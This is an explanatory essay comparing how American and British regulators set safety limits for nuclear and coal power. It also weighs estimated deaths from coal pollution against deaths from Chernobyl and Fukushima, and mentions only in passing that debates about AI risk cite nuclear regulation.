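# Why nuclear power has faced stricter safety rules than coal, and what that implies for AI

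## The rules for nuclear plants and the rules for coal plants

Nuclear power and coal have both supplied a large share of the world's electricity for decades, but governments have regulated their dangers very differently. Before running a reactor in the United States, a company must persuade a federal agency that the plant is safe. It must also keep people's exposure from routine releases of radiation to a small fraction of what they receive from nature, and prepare for very unlikely accidents. Coal plants kill far more people per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution, yet the limits on them came later and were looser. Scholars of risk regulation disagree about why. Some see a bias against new technology, some see a defensible response to possible catastrophe, and others think the mistake was regulating coal too little. People who argue about how much risk to accept from advanced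 artificial intelligence (AI) have lately cited nuclear power both as a warning and as a model.

### What each plant releases, and who regulates it

Coal and nuclear plants both boil water and send the steam through a turbine. A coal plant gets its heat from a furnace, and a nuclear plant gets it from fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in fuel that sits in water. In a boiling-water reactor, that water turns to steam and drives the turbine. In a pressurised-water reactor, it stays liquid and heats a second loop of water, which makes the steam. *Risks of Energy Systems*, a National Academies survey from the end of the 1970s, estimated that a one-gigawatt plant, enough for about a million people, needs 3 million tons of coal or 150 tons of uranium oxide a year.

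Burning that much coal produces carbon dioxide, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, mercury and a great deal of ash, some of which, called fly ash, rises with the flue gas. Coal also contains traces of uranium and thorium, which leave with the ash. In *Radiological Impact of Airborne Effluents of Coal-Fired and Nuclear Power Plants* (1977), McBride, Moore and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found from federal data on 696 large steam plants that American coal averaged 13.4 percent ash in 1972 and that about 8 percent of the ash escaped into the air. That comes to more than 30,000 tons a year for a one-gigawatt plant. A nuclear plant burns nothing, and in normal running it vents only small amounts of radioactive gas, chiefly krypton, xenon, tritium and carbon-14, with traces of iodine. Nearly all of its radioactivity stays inside the fuel, so the main danger is an accident that releases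 it.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed American reactors until the mid-1970s, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), created in 1970, sets air pollution standards for coal plants, and the states do most of the work of meeting them. The EPA also sets some radiation standards that the NRC enforces.

The coal industry was regulated too. By the National Academies' count, close to 90 units of the federal government set or enforced environmental and health standards, and a new surface coal mine needed some 90 permits. A fossil-fuelled plant took 8 to 10 years to build and a nuclear plant 10 to 12, and the regulation of risk was a major cause in both cases. The two industries differ more sharply in how they are regulated. Nuclear regulation works mainly by screening, in which the applicant must show that a plant is safe to get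 permission to run it. Coal regulation has worked mainly by standard setting, in which an agency must build a case that an activity already under way is harmful before tightening the rules.

### Measuring radiation

A rem is a unit of radiation dose, weighted for the biological damage that different kinds of radiation do. One hundred rem make a sievert, the international unit. Limits for the public are measured in millirem, or thousandths of a rem. For comparison, natural background radiation from cosmic rays, rocks and the body's own potassium gave the average American about 130 millirem a year in the figures that McBride and colleagues used. Later estimates that include radon gas in homes are roughly 300 millirem.

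Regulators also need a measure of the dose to a whole population. They add up each person's dose in rem and give the total in man-rem, or person-rem. The total is 100 man-rem whether 10,000 people each receive 10 millirem or 100 people each receive 1 rem.

Adding doses up in this way makes sense only if cancer risk rises in proportion to dose. This is the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the usual form of the view that no dose is safe. In the first decades of the twentieth century, scientists thought that radiation caused tumours in animals through gross tissue damage, which implied a threshold below which it did no harm. *Fundamentals of Risk Assessment* (Whipple, 1986) describes how animal experiments at lower doses undermined that belief in the 1940s, and how the no-threshold view had prevailed by the early 1950s. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most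 countries follow, therefore stopped looking for a harmless level and aimed for a risk "small compared to the other hazards of life". Whipple observes that specialists understood from then on that defining a "safe" exposure was a matter of policy as well as science.

LNT converts any dose into an expected number of cancers. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants; Radionuclides* (1989) puts the lifetime cancer risk from natural background radiation, excluding radon, at about 3 in 1,000, and the national toll at some 10,000 cancers a year. Five millirem a year is about one twenty-sixth of a 130-millirem background, so under LNT a lifetime at that dose carries a risk of roughly 1 in 9,000. Nobody has detected extra cancers at that dose, and nobody is likely to, because there would be too few to distinguish from the cancers people get anyway. Researchers at Oak Ridge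 ran experiments with as many as 25,000 animals, but Whipple still cites radiation as an example of the limits to what research can settle.

If no dose of radiation is safe, people need protection even from doses below the legal limit. Regulators therefore added ALARA, the duty to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" even below that limit (a 2026 proposal would drop it). Under the American rule, regulators and operators must weigh the state of technology and the economics of an improvement against its benefits to health.

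### Limits on routine releases

The oldest general radiation limit, in Title 10, Part 20 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 20), allowed a member of the public a whole-body dose of 500 millirem a year and limited the average across a population to 170. The NRC cut the individual limit to 100 millirem in 1991, and it remains there today. That is roughly the dose a person at sea level gets each year from background radiation other than radon.

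Reactor designers had worked to much lower doses since the mid-1970s. In Appendix I to 10 CFR 50, the federal rules on reactor licensing, the NRC set numerical guides for ALARA at light-water reactors, the type that nearly all American plants use. For airborne releases, the guides are 5 millirem a year to the whole body and 15 to any organ from iodine and particles. For liquid releases, they are 3 to the whole body and 10 to any organ. McBride and colleagues noted that these values were about a hundred times lower than the earlier ones. The average American of their day received 5 millirem from natural sources in two weeks.

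These are design objectives, and an applicant has to show by calculation that a plant will meet them. The usual calculation was deliberately pessimistic. The Oak Ridge version assumed that a person stood outdoors at the plant boundary all year and ate only food from that spot, including milk from a cow that grazed there.

An operator that met the guides still had to add treatment equipment wherever it cost less than about $1,000 for each man-rem it would prevent among people within 50 miles. A filter that spared the surrounding population 20 man-rem a year was mandatory if it cost less than $20,000 a year. The value this placed on a life depends on how many man-rem are assumed to cause one death. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed $100 per man-rem for decisions about accident safety and equated that with $1 million per life saved. By the same conversion, the Appendix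 I figure equals $10 million per life saved.

EPA then set a limit for the industry as a whole. Under 40 CFR 190, in force from December 1979, the combined operations of the uranium fuel cycle may give no member of the public more than 25 millirem a year to the whole body or any organ except the thyroid, which has a limit of 75. EPA's definition of the cycle includes milling, enrichment, fuel fabrication, power generation and reprocessing, but not mining, waste disposal sites or the transport of radioactive material.

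### The 1986 safety goals

All of these figures are for plants working as designed. For accidents, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 set a standard of "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and Congress left regulators to decide what that meant. According to the NRC's official history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, AEC engineers imagined severe accidents, made conservative assumptions about the consequences, and required successive layers of protection, including a containment building and distance from towns. They had no way to calculate the remaining risk until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, so strict regulation of reactors began before there was any official estimate of how dangerous they were.

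In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Two official inquiries told the NRC to state how safe a reactor had to be. In October 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of outside experts, sent the NRC a trial set of numerical safety goals.

The committee derived its limit on deaths across society directly from a comparison with coal. It used an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 1 to 20 per terawatt-hour. For delayed cancer deaths from reactor accidents, it proposed an upper limit of 10 per 10 billion kilowatt-hours and a goal of fewer than 2. The upper limit for reactors therefore equaled the low end of the estimate for coal. For early deaths, which occur soon after an accident, the committee proposed limits five times lower and gave slightly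 more weight to accidents that kill many people at once.

The Commission kept the comparison but dropped the arithmetic. It published a draft in 1982, revised it in 1983 for a two-year trial, and issued the final policy statement in August 1986. The first of its two qualitative goals is that individuals should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants. The second is that the risks nuclear plants impose on society should be "comparable to or less than the risks of generating electricity by viable competing ..." and should add little to society's other risks. In March 1986 the advisory committee split over whether to strike "comparable to" and require reactors to be safer than their competitors, but the Commission deliberately kept the phrase.

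Two numerical objectives stand behind these goals, and neither mentions coal:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

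The familiar risk limits come from applying the 0.1 percent ratio to US death rates. Accidents killed about 500 per million Americans in 1974, according to the National Academies, and 0.1 percent of that is 5 in 10 million per year. Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000 Americans a year, which gives a limit of 2 in a million per year. According to the NRC, the Commission believed that the 0.1 percent ratio reflected both qualitative goals, so it never set a separate number for the comparison with other ways of making electricity.

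An objective based on the harm from coal would have been far looser. If 50,000 people live within ten miles of a one-gigawatt plant, the cancer objective would allow 0.1 deaths a year, or about 0.015 per terawatt-hour, compared with the 1 to 20 per terawatt-hour that the advisory committee had attributed to coal. This estimate is crude and leaves out cancers beyond ten miles, which a large accident would certainly cause. Still, the gap is so large that it is hard to argue that the NRC based its objectives on the harm the alternative to a reactor would cause.

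The best-known reactor safety figure is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The drafts of 1982 and 1983 required the likelihood of a large-scale core melt to be below that level, but the final statement left this limit out. The Commission instead suggested that its staff examine a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The staff spent several years trying to define a "large release", concluded that any definition would be far stricter than the health objectives it was meant to stand for, and gave up in 1993 with the Commission's approval. Meanwhile, the Commission had returned to the 1-in-10,000 figure in June 1990, when it called a core damage frequency (the estimated yearly chance of an accident that damages the fuel core) below that level a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

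To get a licence, an applicant must comply with the Commission's detailed rules, which counts as adequate protection, but does not have to meet any of these numbers. The Commission meant the goals as a standard for judging its own regulations, and in 1990 it repeated that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. It had also looked at risk studies for a sample of plants and found that the plants did better than the health objectives required, which, it said, "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism in regulations".

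Once a plant has its licence, the burden of proof shifts to the NRC. Under its "backfit" rule, the agency can require an improvement beyond adequate protection only if it shows that the change would increase safety substantially and that the increase justifies the cost. The term "screening" therefore fits the licensing of a reactor much better than it fits the changes the NRC may demand afterwards.

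### The limits on coal plants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 regulated coal in two ways. EPA set standards for outdoor air quality, and the states drew up plans to meet them. The law required EPA to base these standards on health alone. The National Academies explained that neither the cost of meeting a standard nor the existence of suitable technology was relevant to setting it. On paper, that is stricter than ALARA, which always allows for cost. However, the standards applied to the air over a district with many chimneys, not to each chimney. At the end of the 1970s, most American cities did not meet the ozone standard.

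The second approach limited what new plants could release from the chimney itself. In December 1971 EPA capped particulate emissions at 0.1 pound for every million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in the fuel. A million Btu is the heat in roughly 85 pounds of coal, so the cap allowed about 1 percent of the ash to escape. The average plant of 1972 released eight times as much, and McBride and colleagues expected the whole industry to take some time to comply. EPA tightened the cap to 0.03 pound for plants begun after September 1978.

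A cap of this kind is based on what a good filter can catch. Nobody had to calculate the dose to a neighbour or the deaths in the next county, and a plant that met the cap had no general duty to do better. The closest equivalent to ALARA was a later requirement that new plants use the "best available control technology" even where the air was already clean. The National Academies called this "a philosophy of playing it safe" and estimated that it added about 25 percent to the cost of building a plant. Existing plants had no such precautionary rule.

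Radioactivity is the one pollutant for which coal and nuclear plants can be compared under the same rule. McBride and colleagues did this by modelling a coal plant that released 1 percent of its ash and applying the calculation used for reactors. The most exposed neighbour received 1.9 millirem to the whole body, below the Appendix I guide of 5, and 18.2 to the bones, above the guide of 15. Their model boiling-water reactor also exceeded the guide for organs, with 36.9 millirem to the thyroid. A real reactor with that result would have had to cut its iodine releases or find a better site, whereas a real coal plant had to do nothing because Appendix I did not apply to it. Doses are proportional to the ash released, so at the 1972 average of 8 percent, the same coal plant would have given its neighbour about 15 millirem to the whole body and 146 to the bones, nearly six times the organ limit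 in 40 CFR 190. The pessimistic assumption about local food inflates the coal plant's figures more than the reactor's, since food accounts for most of the coal dose.

EPA considered regulating radioactive emissions from coal-fired boilers. In March 1989 it included the boilers among the sources of airborne radioactive material it was re-examining under section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which covers hazardous air pollutants. Two years earlier, in a case about vinyl chloride, a federal appeals court had ruled that decisions under this section need two steps. First the agency decides what risk is acceptable, on health grounds only. Then it sets a standard that gives "an ample margin of safety", when it may also consider cost and feasibility. In its final rule that December, EPA said it would ordinarily accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, and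 would try to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million.

EPA set no standard for coal boilers. The NRC gave the reason in its comments to EPA on the rule, where it wrote that EPA had acknowledged, for coal-fired boilers among others, that the court's ruling did not require it to issue a standard where an ample margin of safety already existed.

That reasoning looks defensible by EPA's own standard. Scaled against the background risk, the 1.9 millirem from the Oak Ridge model plant means a lifetime risk of about 1 in 20,000, which is within the presumptive limit. The average plant of 1972 would have exceeded the limit, at about 1 in 3,000, but controls on ash had improved considerably by 1989. The decision covered only radioactivity, and coal power plants stayed exempt from federal rules on other toxic air pollutants for another two decades.

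EPA's rule imposed a standard on NRC licensees on top of the limits they already met. The NRC cited the coal decision because it wanted its licensees to receive the same treatment as the boilers. Congress granted this in part. According to EPA (1995), the Clean Air Act amendments of November 1990 let the agency decline to regulate NRC licensees if it found the NRC's own programme sufficient, and EPA later withdrew its rule for them.

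Section 112 has since been used to criticise the NRC. In *Will Risk Aversion at the NRC Avert the Energy Transition?*, Danish, Stein and Libus (2024) argue that the NRC insists on eliminating even the most remote risks, and they recommend EPA's approach as a model for it. (Stein directs the nuclear programme at the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power.) But the two agencies' official risk targets are close. The NRC's cancer objective of two in a million per year adds up over 70 years to 1.4 in 10,000, slightly above EPA's presumptive limit. If the NRC is much stricter than EPA, the difference must come from the NRC's detailed rules and the way it applies them.

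### British practice

Britain has relied less on fixed numerical limits. Its nuclear regulator, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation, licenses each site and applies the same public dose limit as the NRC, 1 millisievert (100 millirem) a year. Even below that limit, the operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of any further step would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This test comes from a 1949 court case about a death in a coal mine.

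In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed that the acceptable frequency of a reactor accident should depend on how much radioactive iodine it would release, years before American regulators had a method for estimating either the frequency or the release. The Health and Safety Executive later set 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that any large industrial plant should impose on a member of the public, and suggested a limit ten times stricter, 1 in 100,000, for new nuclear stations. Air pollution inspectors regulated coal-fired stations. They asked for the "best practicable means" of control and negotiated the details with each operator.

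The main American rules compare as follows.

| Hazard | Level | Who had to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: routine dose to any member of the public (10 CFR 20) | 500 millirem a year; 100 since the 1991 revision | Applicant shows compliance before the plant runs |
| Nuclear: airborne releases (10 CFR 50, Appendix I) | 5 millirem a year to the whole body, 15 to organs from iodine and particles | Applicant shows that the design meets the guides, and adds equipment that costs less than $1,000 per man-rem saved |
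| Nuclear: dose from the uranium fuel cycle (40 CFR 190) | 25 millirem a year; 75 to the thyroid | Operators show compliance |
| Nuclear: deaths from accidents (1986 safety goals) | 0.1 percent of other risks: about 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death, 2 in a million for cancer | NRC tests its own rules against the goals; no single plant has to prove that it meets them |
| Nuclear: core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | As above; a benchmark below the health objectives |
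| Coal: particulates from new plants | 0.1 pound per million Btu (1971); 0.03 for plants begun after September 1978 | EPA justifies the cap; the owner then meets it |
| Coal: pollutants in outdoor air | A concentration for each pollutant | EPA makes the case on health evidence; states plan how to comply |
| Coal: radioactive material in the air | No federal standard | EPA would have had to find the existing margin of safety too small, and did not |
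| Coal: total deaths per plant | No goal | Nobody |

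## What coal and nuclear plants do to people's health

Almost all of the harm from coal plants comes from fine particles in the air. Most of the deaths attributed to nuclear power followed two accidents, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Routine radiation causes very little of the harm from either industry, although most of the numerical limits on reactors apply to it. The best-known comparison between the two industries is also about radiation, and people often misquote it.

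### Radiation in normal running

McBride and colleagues compared a coal plant and two reactors, each of 1,000 megawatts, at the same imaginary site in the Midwest, with the weather of St. Louis and 3.5 million people within 88.5 kilometres (55 miles). They assumed that the coal contained 1 part per million of uranium and 2 of thorium, and that 1 percent of the ash escaped from the chimney. For the reactors, they took the NRC's estimates of annual releases. They used computer models to trace each substance through air, rain, soil, crops, beef and milk to the people nearby, assuming that everyone ate only local food. The team reported the results in 1977 and published a version in *Science* in 1978, as *Radiological impact of airborne effluents of coal and nuclear plants*.

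| Dose to the whole population, man-rem a year | Coal plant | Boiling-water reactor | Pressurised-water reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 18–23 | 13 | 13 |
| Bone | 180–249 | 21 | 20 |
| Lungs | 21–34 | 8 | 9 |
| Thyroid | 18–23 | 37 | 12 |

The ranges for coal cover chimneys 50 to 300 metres tall. The coal plant gave the population a larger dose than either reactor to every organ except the thyroid, which received more from the boiling-water reactor because of the iodine it released. That reactor exceeded the Appendix I guide for the most exposed person's thyroid only if a dairy cow grazed at the plant boundary all year. For the same release, the NRC had calculated a thyroid dose of 11.7 millirem, which is within the guide.

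The coal plant gave these larger doses even though it released far less radioactivity. It released less than 2 curies a year (a curie is 37 billion atomic decays a second), mostly as radon, while the boiling-water reactor released more than 7,000 and the pressurised-water reactor about 14,000. Nearly all of the reactors' output was gas, which drifts away, decays and hardly enters the body. The coal plant's output included radium, which rain washes onto fields close to the chimney. People then eat it, and the body stores it in bone as it does calcium. Two forms of radium accounted for 88 percent of the whole-body dose from coal, and about 94 percent of that dose came through food.

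The result therefore depends on how much local food people eat. When McBride and colleagues assumed that nobody ate any, the whole-body dose from coal fell from 21 man-rem to 1.2 (for a 100-metre chimney), below the reactors' 4.3 and 3.1. The coal plant gives a higher whole-body dose than both reactors only if people get nearly 30 percent of their food from the area. Its bone dose is higher than the reactors' however much local food people eat.

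The estimated dose also depends on the coal. One part per million of uranium was a fair figure for a typical sample, but a few samples contained more than 20. The arithmetic average across the 799 samples was 1.8 parts per million of uranium and 4.7 of thorium. Using those averages would nearly double the estimated whole-body dose.

This finding supports the claim that a coal plant can expose its neighbours to as much radiation as a properly working reactor, or more. The researchers compared what escapes into the air from each plant in a normal year, and did not include spent fuel. A popular version of the finding, that coal ash is more radioactive than nuclear waste, is false. Fly ash contains a few times as much radium as ordinary soil, whereas a person standing beside an unshielded fuel assembly just out of a reactor would receive a fatal dose within minutes.

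Even that claim has limits, most of which the researchers stated. They modelled plants and did not measure doses. They left out uranium mining, fuel reprocessing and nuclear waste, as well as coal mining and ash disposal. Most of the radioactivity in coal ends up in the ash that the plant keeps. Operators usually flushed this ash into ponds, and nobody knew how fast the radioactive material leached out.

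Better filters have since changed the comparison. The assumed ash release of 1 percent was low for 1977, when the latest industry average was 8 percent, but it is high for a modern plant. EPA's tighter 1978 cap allows about 0.3 percent. At that rate, the whole-body dose from the model coal plant would be about 7 man-rem a year, roughly half the dose from either reactor. Some of the captured ash still exposes people to radiation, because it goes into the concrete in their houses.

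The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) made the most thorough later comparison. According to Frontline's *Radiation from power*, the committee put the collective dose from the world's coal power in 2010 at 670 to 1,400 man-sieverts, depending on the age of the plants, and the dose from nuclear power at 130. Coal supplied about three times as much electricity, so its dose per kilowatt-hour was about two to three and a half times as large. The UN Information Service's *New UN study assesses radiation exposure from electricity generation technologies* (2017) reports that the committee treated the two as roughly equal in the short term. Over hundreds of years, nuclear power gives the higher dose because tiny doses from long-lived materials add up. For either source, the average person's dose is far below 1 percent of natural background. Coal miners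 as a group receive more radiation than any other workers in electricity generation.

Doses to the people living closest to the plants also look smaller than they did in 1977. The European Nuclear Society's *Radiation exposure power plants* gives a maximum of 0.1 to 0.4 millirem a year for hard coal and 0.01 to 0.5 for nuclear. The Oak Ridge model gave 1.9 for coal and 1.8 to 4.6 for the reactors.

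The linear no-threshold model can convert these doses into deaths, using the risk of roughly 5 percent per sievert that radiation protection bodies use. The highest whole-body figure for the Oak Ridge coal plant, 23 man-rem, is 0.23 man-sieverts, which implies 0.0115 deaths a year, or one death every 87 years of operation. Counting the bone dose separately might double or triple the number of deaths. A plant with the 1972 average ash release would cause about 0.09 deaths a year. The reactors, at 13 man-rem, would cause about 0.0065. The same 3.5 million people receive about 455,000 man-rem a year from natural background radiation, about 20,000 times what they receive from the coal plant.

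Radiation is therefore a poor reason to choose either a reactor or a coal plant over the other. The Appendix I guides also seem to address a very small problem precisely, at least for releases during normal operation.

### Deaths from coal

Coal plants emit sulphur dioxide, which forms sulphate particles in the air. These make up most of the fine particles (PM2.5, less than 2.5 micrometres across) that people breathe from coal plants. They travel hundreds of miles, penetrate deep into the lungs and raise the risk of death from heart and lung disease.

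In January 1977, an appeal board within the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) criticised the environmental analysis for a proposed nuclear plant at Hartsville, Tennessee, because it described the reactor's emissions in detail but gave no matching account of coal's. NRC staff responded that year with *Health Effects Attributable to Coal and Nuclear Fuel Cycle Alternatives* (Gotchy, 1977), which estimated deaths from both fuels, from mine to waste, for a 1,000-megawatt plant running for a year at 80 percent of capacity. Such a plant generates about 7 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 7 billion kilowatt-hours.

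Gotchy attributed 15 to 120 deaths a year to coal, or about 2 to 17 per TWh, and 0.47 deaths a year to nuclear power, or about 0.07 per TWh. The coal range is close to the 1 to 20 deaths per TWh that the NRC's advisory committee used in its trial safety goals three years later. Gotchy expected new pollution and mining rules to cut the coal figure by about half, and warned that published estimates for coal differed by up to a factor of 100.

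By his figures, coal trains alone killed about 1.2 people a year for each plant, mostly at level crossings, which is more than the whole nuclear fuel cycle did. That number came from accident statistics, so it didn't depend on any theory about pollution. Three-quarters of the nuclear deaths were among workers, chiefly uranium miners, and routine releases from the reactor accounted for only 0.011 deaths among the public. Federal rules at the time required analysts to assume that the electricity for enriching uranium came from coal plants. That assumption raised the nuclear total to between 1.1 and 5.4 deaths, most of them caused by coal.

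Serious reactor accidents contributed 0.04 deaths a year to the nuclear total. This was an estimate from the Reactor Safety Study, since no serious accident had yet happened at a commercial plant. If the true number of accident deaths were twenty times higher, the nuclear total would be about 1.2 deaths a year, still less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for coal.

Most of the death rates people quote today come from *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, an article on Our World in Data, a data website based at Oxford. It gives 24.6 deaths per TWh for coal, 18.4 for oil, 2.8 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. A town of 150,000 Europeans uses about 1 TWh a year, so at these rates about 25 people would die each year if the town ran on coal, compared with one every 33 years if it ran on nuclear power.

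These numbers come from different methods. The coal figure is from a 2007 paper in *The Lancet* by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, which drew on models of European power plants. Estimates of this kind start with a plant's emissions, calculate how much pollution reaches people, and multiply that exposure by a risk coefficient from studies of city populations. They also count accidents in mines and in transport. For nuclear power, Our World in Data divided the 2,747 deaths it attributes to Chernobyl and Fukushima by the 96,876 TWh of electricity that reactors generated from 1965 to 2021. The nuclear figure leaves out deaths among uranium miners and deaths from routine releases. Adding deaths among workers at the rate Gotchy estimated would raise it from 0.03 to about 0.08 deaths per TWh, which is still about 1/300 of the coal figure.

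The coal figure is probably too low for the world. Power plants in much of Asia have weaker controls than European ones and are closer to cities, and research since 2007 has generally raised the estimated risk from particles. Our World in Data multiplied the 2007 rates by world electricity output and got 280,000 deaths a year from fossil-fuel electricity. It then attributed 12 percent of newer estimates of all air pollution deaths to power generation and got 1.1 to 2.55 million. Scaling up the coal rate by the same ratio gives 93 to 224 deaths per TWh.

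That calculation is rough. It assumes that the old figures for coal, oil and gas were all too low by the same factor, and its upper end relies on a study that estimated more than twice as many deaths as the main alternative. No one has properly replaced the 2007 paper, and Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) still uses it.

### How many Americans coal plants have killed

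The United States allows a better test because nearly everyone over 65 is enrolled in Medicare, the public health insurance programme. In *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*, Henneman, Choirat and colleagues (2023) modelled how sulphur dioxide from 480 coal plants spread each year and estimated the resulting fine particles in every postal district. They compared these estimates with Medicare death records covering 650 million person-years from 1999 to 2016. Each additional microgram of coal particles per cubic metre of air was associated with a death rate slightly more than 1 percent higher, about twice the increase found for fine particles in general. The team also calculated how many people would have lived longer if the plants had released no sulphur dioxide.

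Henneman and colleagues estimate that pollution from US coal plants killed 460,000 people between 1999 and 2020, with a statistical range of 420,000 to 500,000. About 390,000 of those deaths occurred from 1999 to 2007, an average of more than 43,000 a year. By 2020, annual deaths had fallen to 1,600. Average exposure had dropped from 2.34 micrograms per cubic metre to 0.07 as plants installed scrubbers (equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from the flue gas), switched fuel or closed. At the Keystone plant in Pennsylvania, scrubbers cut deaths from about 640 a year to about 80. The researchers attribute much of the national decline to rules made under the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990.

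Dividing the deaths by the electricity produced gives a rate that can be compared with the European one. American coal plants generated about 2,000 TWh a year in the early 2000s and about 770 in 2020, so the death rate fell from roughly 22 per TWh to 2, counting only people over 65. The early rate is close to the 24.6 in the usual comparison, but the 2020 rate is less than a tenth of it. Applying the usual figure to an American coal plant today therefore overstates the harm considerably.

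The more recent American estimates are probably somewhat low, however. Rasel, Cohan and colleagues (2026), in *Emissions Reductions at Coal Power Plants Continue to Offer Routes*, note that the dispersion model assumes the air chemistry of 2005 and may now underestimate how much sulphur dioxide turns into particles. Using 2023 emissions, they attributed about 1,170 deaths a year among older people to the 94 coal facilities that would have to close for nine counties to meet EPA's 2024 limit on fine particles.

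The total of 460,000 is also less certain than its statistical range suggests. About half of it depends on the finding that particles from coal are twice as harmful as others. With the standard risk coefficients, the total falls to 240,000 or 200,000. Henneman and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers have found little sign of extra harm from coal particles. For 2006, a different air-quality model gave 20,000 deaths, compared with 35,000 from theirs. Other checks raised the total, one to 650,000 and another to 790,000. The reasonable range is therefore about 200,000 to 800,000 deaths over 22 years, and even the low end averages more than 9,000 a year.

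### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Estimates of deaths from Chernobyl vary by a factor of more than a hundred. The explosion killed 2 workers, and 28 more workers and firefighters died of acute radiation sickness in the following weeks. Another 19 people who had survived radiation sickness died by 2006, mostly from causes with no clear link to radiation.

Children who drank contaminated milk took in radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. Doctors recorded 19,233 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2015 among people in the affected regions who were under 18 at the time, and UNSCEAR attributed about a quarter of them to radiation. Few people die of this cancer. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) assumes that 2 to 8 percent of the patients in that quarter will, or 96 to 384 people. Its total of 433 deaths is the top of that range plus all 49 of the workers.

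This total is correct only if nobody else died. Millions of people across Europe received small doses, and under the linear no-threshold model some of them will die of cancer as a result. In 2005 the World Health Organization used that model to estimate up to 4,000 deaths. Other estimates from the same period, which covered more of Europe, ranged from 16,000 to 60,000.

UNSCEAR rejects such projections, warning that it is "inappropriate to use collective effective dose for risk projections" because the uncertainties are too great (quoted in Anthropocene Institute's *What if Chernobyl had been a coal burning power plant*, 2026). Our World in Data reports that cancer rates in Ukraine were no higher in places closer to Chernobyl, and takes this as a sign that doses below some level do no harm.

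The evidence from Ukraine is too weak to support that conclusion. The World Health Organization's estimate of 4,000 deaths covers about 600,000 of the most exposed people, about 100,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. A 4 percent increase is hard to detect when screening, smoking and medical care also vary from place to place. The lack of a visible effect rules out a very large toll near the plant, but it is consistent with either no deaths or a few thousand.

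Radiation accounts for little of the death toll from the Fukushima accident. The Japanese government has attributed one death to it, that of a worker who developed lung cancer. The other 2,313 deaths in the toll came from the evacuation, in which more than 160,000 people left their homes. Some were moved out of hospitals and care homes, and many lived for months in crowded gyms and schools. It is hard to say how many of those who died would have died anyway, because the earthquake and tsunami had struck the same region. Nobody knows how many evacuees would have died of radiation if they had stayed.

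Fukushima accounts for 84 percent of the deaths in the usual figure for nuclear power, so the figure mostly measures harm from the evacuation. It excludes any deaths from the coal that Japan burned in place of its idle reactors.

The lower rows of this table show that the nuclear death rate varies greatly with the estimate of Chernobyl deaths used, but stays well below the usual figure for coal. Rates marked with an asterisk are calculated here from the published totals.

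| Estimate | Deaths per TWh | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, United States, expected for 1975–85 | 2–17* | Gotchy |
| Coal, Europe, 2007 | 24.6 | Markandya and Wilkinson |
| Coal, world, scaled to newer research | 93–224 | Our World in Data |
| Coal, United States, 1999–2007, people over 65 | about 22* | Henneman and colleagues |
| Coal, United States, 2020, people over 65 | about 2* | Henneman and colleagues |
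| Nuclear, with 433 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.03 | Our World in Data |
| Nuclear, with 4,000 | 0.07* | Our World in Data |
| Nuclear, with 16,000 to 60,000 | 0.2–0.6* | Our World in Data |

Even with the highest estimate of Chernobyl's death toll, European coal is about 38 times as deadly as nuclear power. In the comparison least favourable to nuclear power, which uses the same estimate and American coal in 2020, coal is about three times as deadly. That comparison sets a Soviet reactor without a containment structure against some of the cleanest coal plants ever run.

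The comparison favors nuclear less clearly when it covers only the Chernobyl station. The Anthropocene Institute calculates that the station's four reactors and the two planned ones would have generated about 1,377 TWh over their full lives. At the European rate of deaths per TWh, coal plants producing that much electricity would kill about 34,000 people. That is nearly 80 times the lowest estimate of the accident's death toll, but it falls in the middle of the highest estimated range.

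Averages like these can also mislead if the record is too short to include rare disasters. Hydropower has caused about 1.3 deaths per TWh since 1965, and 171,000 of its 176,000 deaths came from the failure of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975. Without that event, hydropower's rate would be 0.04, about the same as nuclear power's, so an estimate made in 1974 would have greatly understated the danger of dams.

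### Low doses of radiation and low levels of particles

Critics of nuclear power often doubt the low estimates for Chernobyl, and defenders of coal often doubt the high estimates for air pollution. Both disputes are about how researchers estimate harm at low exposures. Researchers draw a line from the harm observed at high exposures down towards zero, then multiply the tiny risk to each person by a very large number of people.

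Estimates of the harm from low doses of radiation are extrapolated from much higher doses. Sagan and Afifi (1978), in *The Biological Basis for Standard Setting for Environmental Pollutants*, explain that the good data came from doses a few hundred to a few thousand times natural background, largely from atomic bomb survivors and patients treated with radiation. Several curves fit those data equally well. Most experts chose a straight line through zero as the prudent option because it did not dismiss the possibility of harm at low doses.

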